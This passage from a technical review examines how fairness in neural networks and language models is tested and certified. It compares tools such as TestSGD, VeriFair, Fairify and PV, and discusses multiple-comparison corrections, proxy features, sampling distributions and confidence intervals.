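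The threshold also applies only to the group that the rule set describes, so very few people may fall outside it. In the top finding for Bank Marketing, the group is clients aged 10 to 89, who are nearly all the clients. The gap arises because the network predicts deposits far more often for the few aged 90 or over. The threshold would have excluded a rule set that described those few directly. The samples outside the group are slightly altered copies of their records, so 1,000 samples don't provide as much evidence as 1,000 people would. A simple fix would be to require at least 5% support both inside and outside the group.

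Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that this gap may have underlying reasons and say that human experts must decide whether it is discrimination. That is true of every row in the table, but in this row the size of the comparison group is a problem even before experts judge the gap.

Lowering the threshold also has a drawback, because a very small group's score may be partly luck. *FairRec* (Guo, Li and colleagues, 2023) adapted TestSGD's filter to test recommender systems, which suggest products or films. On a shopping dataset with 5,889 users, checking every group except the very smallest gave a largest gap of 0.82 in one measure of recommendation quality, on a scale from 0 to 1. The largest gap fell to 0.47 with a threshold of 0.2%, and to 0.03 with a threshold of 0.5%. The filter clearly missed the extreme groups, but any group that the 0.2% threshold removed had fewer than 12 users.

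### The largest of many estimates

TestSGD's guarantee applies to one rule set chosen in advance, but the reported gap is the largest of hundreds or thousands of estimates. The group with the largest estimated gap is likely to be one whose estimate came out too high by chance.

If a network labeled exactly half the reviews in every group as positive, all the true gaps would be zero. With 1,537 samples per side, each estimated gap would have a standard error of 1.8 points. TestSGD made 876 such estimates for IMDB, and the largest of that many would typically be about 6 points by chance. Zhang and colleagues report a gap of 6.6 points for IMDB. Their figures are averages of three runs, which makes a chance result that large less likely, but the stated margin of about 5 points does not account for the other 875 rule sets.

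The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the permitted failure probability among all the rule sets. For an overall failure probability of 5% and 880 rule sets, this replaces the factor 1.96 with about 4.03. The margin for the largest Census Income gap is then 6.9 points, so the true gap is at least 13 points, still above a tolerance of 10. For Crime, with 13,282 rule sets, the margin is about 8 points, which is small compared with the gap of 60.7. For IMDB, the margin is 7.3 points on a single run, so the true gap could be zero.

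Cherian and Candès (2023), in *Statistical Inference for Fairness Auditing*, give an alternative to the Bonferroni correction. They resample the test records with replacement many times and, after adjusting for group size, record the largest error across all groups in each resample. They then use a high percentile of these errors to set margins that hold for all groups at once. These margins are usually narrower than Bonferroni's because the errors of overlapping groups tend to be correlated.

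Cherian and Candès also offer a weaker guarantee for a tester who wants a list of suspect groups and can accept a few false alarms. Each group gets a p-value, the chance of seeing a gap at least this large if the true gap were equal to the tolerance. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure sorts the m p-values from smallest to largest, finds the largest k for which the k-th p-value is at most kα/m, and flags the first k groups. With α = 0.1, at most about 10% of the flags should be false on average. Cherian and Candès applied this to 6,781 COMPAS records to look for groups whose false positive rate (the share of people rated high risk among those who did not reoffend) was more than 5 percentage points above average. They flagged nearly every group of people under 25.

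For an unlimited collection of groups, Cherian and Candès suggest splitting the records, using one half to find suspicious groups and the other to test them. This would suit TestSGD, because a user could run the search on half the records, keep the top rule set, and estimate its gap again with samples made from the other half. The ordinary margin would then be valid because the new samples played no part in choosing the group. Testing one more rule set takes about a second for Census Income.

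Newer work makes these tests faster and ties them more closely to a tolerance. In *Empirical Likelihood-Based Fairness Auditing*, Tang, Xie and colleagues (2026) measure how unevenly the records would have to be weighted for the data to show a hypothesized gap. This avoids resampling and cuts computing time by several orders of magnitude. But they certify a model as fair whenever the data are compatible with a gap of zero, so a model with a large gap can be certified if the sample is small enough.

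Tang, Xie and Zhu (2026), in *Tolerance-Based Fairness Auditing*, instead compute a lower bound on each gap and declare a violation only if the bound exceeds the tolerance. Their guarantee for many groups applies only when the groups do not overlap, but TestSGD's rule sets overlap heavily.

No correction can make up for missing records. *Overcoming the Resolution Limit* (2026) describes how the uncertainty of each estimate eventually exceeds the gap being measured as groups become finer, so a real gap in a small group can go undetected.

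### Other tools that search for groups

Zhang and colleagues compared TestSGD with two older tools on the six tabular networks. Themis, which also tests for individual discrimination, compares the best-treated and worst-treated combinations of feature values. FairFictPlay, from Kearns and colleagues, is mainly a training method in which one program trains a classifier while another looks for the group that the classifier treats most unfairly.

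| Largest gap (points) | TestSGD | Themis | FairFictPlay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Census Income | 20.2 | 26.6 | 13.9 |
| Bank Marketing | 38.2 | 8.4 | 7.6 |
| German Credit | 21.9 | 17.1 | 7.0 |
| COMPAS | 62.4 | 67.3 | 22.4 |
| Law School | 15.0 | 13.5 | 3.7 |
| Crime | 60.7 | no result in 24 h | 38.8 |

TestSGD and FairFictPlay measure different gaps, so TestSGD's higher scores do not show that it searches better. TestSGD compares a group with everyone else, while FairFictPlay compares it with the whole population, including the group itself. If the group is 30% of the population, a 20-point gap with everyone else becomes a 14-point gap with the whole population. TestSGD's clearer advantage is its readable rules. FairFictPlay defines a group by a weighted sum of protected features, which is hard to explain to anyone affected.

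On the same inputs, Themis should score at least as high as TestSGD, apart from sampling error, because the gap between the best and worst combinations is at least as large as the gap between two averages over many combinations. But Themis scored 30 points lower on Bank Marketing, probably because it generates inputs at random, while TestSGD stays close to the training records.

Fairpriori, the tool by Zhou and colleagues, counts predictions in an existing dataset instead of generating samples. It does this while building the groups, and discards a combination of conditions as soon as its support is too low. On hospital records of 101,762 diabetes cases, with a minimum support of 10% and up to three conditions per group, Fairpriori took 29 seconds and TestSGD took 59 minutes. With a minimum support of 90%, which few groups meet, both took about 5.5 seconds. Fairpriori can also compare error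 rates, which TestSGD cannot, but it handles only yes-or-no predictions.

Zhou and colleagues object that TestSGD's score has no sign, so a user cannot tell from it whether the group is better or worse off. The objection is fair, though TestSGD also computes the two rates, which show the direction. Zhou and colleagues also say that counting without sampling eliminates error, but this holds only for the people in the dataset. For predicting how the network will treat future applicants, the dataset is a sample, and estimates for small groups in it have wide margins of error.

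Their COMPAS results also show why a tester should compare a combination of features with each feature alone. The network predicted a low risk for 36.4% of African-American men and 55.8% of all defendants, a gap of 19.4 points. The rate for African-Americans of both sexes was 37.6%, so race alone accounts for nearly all of the gap. TestSGD's tables do not include this comparison, and without it a reader cannot tell whether a reported combination is a hidden problem or a gap that a check on one feature would have found.

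*Auditing Predictive Models for Intersectional Biases* (2023) presents Conditional Bias Scan, which searches within a protected class for subgroups defined by any recorded feature, not just protected ones. It can therefore find a bias that appears only in certain kinds of decision. TestSGD would miss this if the bias averaged out over the whole protected group.

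## Choosing the inputs and the kind of guarantee

A measured gap applies only to the input distribution that the tester sampled, so the same network can pass under one distribution and fail under another. The guarantees in both papers limit the error from drawing too few inputs, but not the error from drawing inputs that don't resemble the people who will apply.

### Uniform inputs and realistic ones

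For tabular data, Sun and colleagues draw each feature uniformly and independently unless the user supplies the real distribution, and their published results use this default. Their Census Income network predicts an income above $50,000 for about 86% of inputs drawn this way. TestSGD instead makes small changes to real training records. Its Census Income network predicts a high income for 29.9% of white and Asian-Pacific men aged 40 to 79, and for 9.7% of everyone else.

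The two networks were trained separately, but the difference must come mainly from the inputs. About 24% of the people in the dataset earn more than $50,000. The 2021 network is 88% accurate, so on records like these it can predict a high income for at most 24 + 12 = 36% of people, well below the 86%. Capital gain is a likely cause, since most people in the data have none, while a uniform draw gives almost everybody some.

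That network's gap of 3 percentage points between men and women therefore applies to an invented population, and more sampling would not make it an estimate for real applicants.

### Why independent sampling hides proxies

Suppose a network approves loans by postcode alone, and 80% of men but 40% of women live in the approved postcode. Among real applicants, the gap in approval rates is 40 percentage points. If the tester draws gender and postcode independently, men and women are equally likely to get the approved postcode, and the gap is zero.

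The tester needs the joint distribution, which is how often each postcode occurs together with each gender. Drawing postcodes at their true overall frequency would not help. If half the applicants are men, 60% of all applicants live in the approved postcode, and the tester would find that the network approves 60% of men and 60% of women.

In fact, a group check with independent inputs is a kind of individual check. Write Z for all the features other than the protected one. Z has the same distribution in both groups, so

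$$\text{gap}=\big|P_Z(D(a,Z)=l)-P_Z(D(b,Z)=l)\big|\le P_Z\big(D(a,Z)\neq D(b,Z)\big).$$

The right-hand side is the share of inputs whose label changes when the protected feature changes from a to b. The gap can't be larger than this, and it is often smaller, because changes in one direction cancel changes in the other. A network that never receives the protected feature has a gap of exactly zero, whatever it has learned about postcodes. This is a serious weakness of the default, since proxies are one of the main reasons to check groups at all. (The Jigsaw checks start from real comments, so they are less exposed to it.)

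Independent sampling also undermines the sensitivity scores, which depend on how much the groups differ in their probability of reaching each state of a feature. If the program draws capital gain independently of gender, the true difference is zero for every state. But with about 1,425 men and 1,425 women, the estimated difference for a state that half of each group reaches will typically be about 1.5 percentage points by chance. Capital gain's top score for Census Income and gender should therefore be sampling noise, unless the team drew the inputs for that analysis in some other way.

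Unlike the scores for input features, the scores for hidden neurons can reflect real differences between men and women. A neuron that receives gender as an input can be active more often for men than for women, even when all the other features are independent of gender. But Sun and colleagues ranked input features and hidden neurons together and adjusted the top ten, so their repair may have adjusted some features that ranked high by luck.

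### A thousand samples from thirty records

TestSGD avoids the proxy problem because each of its samples keeps nearly all the features of a real record. In the postcode example, it would find most of the 40-point gap. But its results can only be as informative as the records it starts from.

The German Credit data that Zhang and colleagues used has 600 records, so a group with the minimum support of 5% contains 30 of them. To get 1,000 samples, TestSGD makes about 33 slightly altered copies of each. If these changes rarely affect the prediction, the 1,000 samples provide about as much information as the 30 original records.

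This matters for the 21.9-point gap in that dataset, where the network predicts good credit for 72.5% of women aged 60 to 69. For 1,000 independent people, the 95% margin on that rate would be 2.8 points. For 30 it is

$$1.96\times\sqrt{\frac{0.725\times0.275}{30}}\approx0.16,$$

or 16 points. If the group is at the minimum size, the true gap for applicants like these could be anywhere from about 5 to 38 points, even before allowing for the fact that TestSGD picked it as the largest of 53. The published margin is correct for the population of altered copies, but few people will want to know about that population.

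A tester can estimate this uncertainty by resampling the original records with replacement, generating new samples from each resample, and measuring how much the gap varies. The estimate is then based on the 30 original records rather than the 1,000 copies generated from them.

Another option is to fit a population model to the data, such as a Bayesian network, which is a set of probability tables in which each feature depends on a few others, for instance income on education and age. The model can generate any number of new inputs that keep the main correlations. But the inputs will lack any correlation that the tables leave out. If the tables omit the link between gender and postcode, postcode will again no longer act as a proxy for gender.

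### FairSquare and VeriFair

After choosing a distribution, the tester must also choose whether to estimate the rates or calculate bounds on them. FairSquare, a tool from 2017, calculates bounds. The user gives it a probability model of the population. FairSquare then divides the space of possible inputs into boxes, uses a constraint solver to find boxes in which the network always makes the same decision, and integrates the probability model over those boxes to find what share of the population they contain.

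Suppose that this puts 30% of women in boxes where the network always approves and 60% in boxes where it always rejects. The other 10% are in boxes that FairSquare has not settled, so the approval rate for women is between 30% and 40%. If the rate for men is between 36% and 41%, it could be as much as 11 points higher than the rate for women, so a check with a tolerance of 10 points is undecided. FairSquare then refines the boxes. If this narrows the ranges to 32–36% for women and 37–39% for men, the gap is between 1 and 7 points, with no sampling error, and the network passes.

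VeriFair, from 2019, draws samples until it has enough to decide, so it stops early when the answer is clear and continues when it is close. An ordinary 95% margin is valid only for one sample size fixed in advance, and checking it after every batch gives many chances to stop on a misleading result. VeriFair therefore uses adaptive concentration inequalities, which give somewhat wider margins that hold at all sample sizes at once.

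Sun and colleagues compared both tools with their own method on the six tabular checks, with independent features and a limit of 15 minutes. FairSquare ran out of time on all six. The other two methods passed every network:

| Check | VeriFair | Markov chain |
|---|---|---|
| Census Income, race | 2.33 s | 0.93 s |
| Census Income, age | 37.14 s | 0.81 s |
| Census Income, gender | 2.19 s | 0.89 s |
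| German Credit, age | 39.29 s | 0.90 s |
| German Credit, gender | 8.23 s | 0.82 s |
| Bank Marketing, age | 245.34 s | 0.97 s |

They report that VeriFair took 62 times as long on average. That figure is the ratio of the total times, and Bank Marketing accounts for nearly three quarters of VeriFair's total. For single checks, the ratio ranges from about 2.5 to 253.

The speed advantage also depends on the small samples described earlier. The team's own stopping rule requires about 111,000 traces, which would take about 38 seconds at the speed of the original gender check. VeriFair took 2.19 seconds. This difference is expected because the stopping rule requires a precise estimate of the gap, while VeriFair only tests whether the gap is above or below a limit.

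German Credit by age failed the main experiment but may have passed here because the age groups were merged or because the criterion was different. The team set the two older tools to require that the lower approval rate be at least 85% of the higher one. This allows a gap of 0.15 times the higher rate, which is looser than 10 percentage points when the higher rate is above two thirds and stricter when it is below. The paper gives neither the two rates nor the criterion for the Markov chain in this comparison, so the pass doesn't overturn the earlier failure.

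### Exact answers about individuals

Some verifiers need no input distribution, because they check whether any discriminatory pair exists at all. Fairify, by Biswas and Rajan, is the best known. It splits the input space into parts, prunes neurons that don't matter within each part, and passes the pruned network to a constraint solver. The solver proves that the part contains no discriminatory pair, finds one, or runs out of time.

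*Uncovering Discrimination Clusters* describes a similar check. It joins two copies of the network, gives them the same unprotected features, and lets the protected ones differ. An exact optimiser then finds the largest difference between the two outputs, and the network is fair if this is at most 0.05. DeepGemini, another tool from 2023, also uses a verifier to search for discriminatory inputs, and it calculates a lower bound on the share of the input space that is free of them.

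These answers are deterministic, with no failure probability. *Provable Fairness Repair for Deep Neural Networks* (2026) extends this kind of guarantee to repair, whereas the 2021 method must sample again to check whether its repair worked. But these deterministic guarantees don't establish group fairness. Boetius, Leue and Sutter point out that a network can satisfy the individual fairness property trivially if its owner withholds the protected feature (*Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks using Branch and Bound*, 2024), so the postcode network would pass Fairify.

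### Exact bounds on group rates

Boetius and colleagues' tool, PV, updates FairSquare's approach by replacing the slow constraint solver with bound propagation. PV takes a box, which is a range of values for each input, and tracks these ranges through the network layer by layer to get a range for the output. If the output range lies entirely on one side of the decision boundary, every input in the box gets the same decision and the box needs no further splitting. Otherwise, PV splits the box in two and repeats the computation on each half, processing the most probable boxes first.

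FairSquare's own tests use two or three inputs and networks with one or two neurons. On the cases that both PV and FairSquare solved, PV took a median of 4 seconds and FairSquare 44 seconds. The small size of these networks explains why FairSquare could not handle the six-layer networks in the 2021 paper.

PV's bounds are certain for the distribution that the user states, apart from rounding errors in the computer's arithmetic, which the tool does not yet track. The harder tests used a Bayesian network fitted to US census data and checked whether the ratio between the sexes' rates of high-income predictions from a neural network stayed within a limit. For a neural network with ten neurons and up to seven input features, PV finished in under 30 minutes on a desktop computer without a graphics processor. It exceeded the one-hour limit with eight features, which allow 2.4 billion combinations.

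The number of neurons mattered much less. With four features, networks of up to 10,000 neurons took about as long to verify as small ones. Boetius and colleagues caution that larger networks bring no benefit on such a simple task, so their decision boundaries may be no more complicated than those of small networks. Four features also allow only 38,000 combinations of values, so one could run every combination through the network and add up the probabilities. The Census Income network of the 2021 paper has 13 features, well above the number PV handled in these tests.

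Guaranteed bounds can be much wider than sampling estimates, as a test unrelated to fairness shows. The task was to find how often a drone collision-avoidance network, with five inputs and six layers of 50 neurons, breaks a safety rule on uniformly random inputs. The true rate is 1.43%. PV bounded it between 0.17% and 2.92% after ten seconds, and between 1.12% and 1.75% after an hour. Sampling 100,000 random inputs would give a 95% margin of error of about 0.07 percentage points, with a small chance that the true rate falls outside it.

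### Certifying language models

Sampling is currently the only practical choice for large language models. Chaudhary, Jain and colleagues (2025) give three reasons in *Lumos*: methods that analyse a network's internals don't scale to these models, their bounds become too loose to be useful, and the owners of closed models don't reveal the weights.

In an earlier paper, *Certifying Counterfactual Bias in LLMs*, Chaudhary, Hu and colleagues (2025) took prompts that differ only in the group they mention, for instance a man or a woman in the same profession. They put the same random prefix in front of each prompt, collected the model's answers, and used an automatic detector to decide whether the answers showed bias. After 50 random prefixes, they used the Clopper–Pearson method to calculate a 95% confidence interval for the probability of unbiased answers. This method is exact for yes-or-no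 counts and does not rely on the normal approximation.

This compares answers to matched prompts, so it measures something closer to individual discrimination than to group fairness. The models ranged from ones with 7 billion parameters to closed systems such as GPT-4, and each certificate usually took a minute or two. With prefixes of random tokens, the average interval for GPT-4 on the gender prompts was 92% to 100%. The lowest average interval was 71% to 92%, for the open model Vicuna-13B on prompts about racial stereotypes.

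An interval of 93% to 100% is the best that 50 samples can give. If all 50 sets of answers are unbiased, the lower limit is

$$0.025^{1/50}\approx0.929.$$

A lower limit of 99% would take about 370 samples with no biased results. So the high scores show only that bias probably affects fewer than about one in 14 of these prompt sets, not that it is rare.

The interval also does not account for mistakes by the detector, which agreed with human judges in only 76% of cases for the gender prompts. A certificate for one kind of prompt does not apply to another. Hardly anyone begins a request with random tokens, and the same models often did much worse with prefixes based on jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around a model's safety training. For GPT-3.5 and the gender prompts, the average interval fell from 92–100% to 44–67%.

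*Lumos* is a small programming language for specifying how to assemble random prompts. It makes the choice of distribution explicit, so others can read, criticise and change it. It can express the earlier bias test as well as new ones. In a privacy test, Chaudhary and colleagues found with 95% confidence that the 4-billion-parameter Qwen-3 had at least a 24% chance of revealing private email information under a set of adversarial prompts.

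### Which guarantee to choose

For a large or closed model, a tester should sample. The basic group check and TestSGD need only the model's inputs and outputs. Only diagnosis and repair require access to the network's internals, although Sun and colleagues describe this as a requirement of their method. A tester can run the basic group check on a language model that screens job applications, using real applications as inputs and the model's yes-or-no recommendations as outputs.

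Exact bounds suit a small network with few features, when the user can state a population model and a wrong verdict would have serious consequences. Their benefit over sampling is smaller than it may seem, because sampling can reach a tiny failure probability with a moderate increase in draws. Under Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound for sampled rates, the number of draws is proportional to ln(2/δ), where δ is the failure probability. Reducing δ from 5% to one in ten billion therefore takes only about 6.4 times as many draws.

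Neither approach corrects a wrong population model. If the model in the postcode example puts 75% of men in the approved postcode when the true figure is 80%, the calculated gap will be 35 points instead of 40, however exact the calculation. In most cases, then, better data on the applicants will help a tester more than replacing a small failure probability with certainty. If the data leave the distribution uncertain, the tester should repeat the check under each plausible distribution and report the largest gap and the distribution that produced it.
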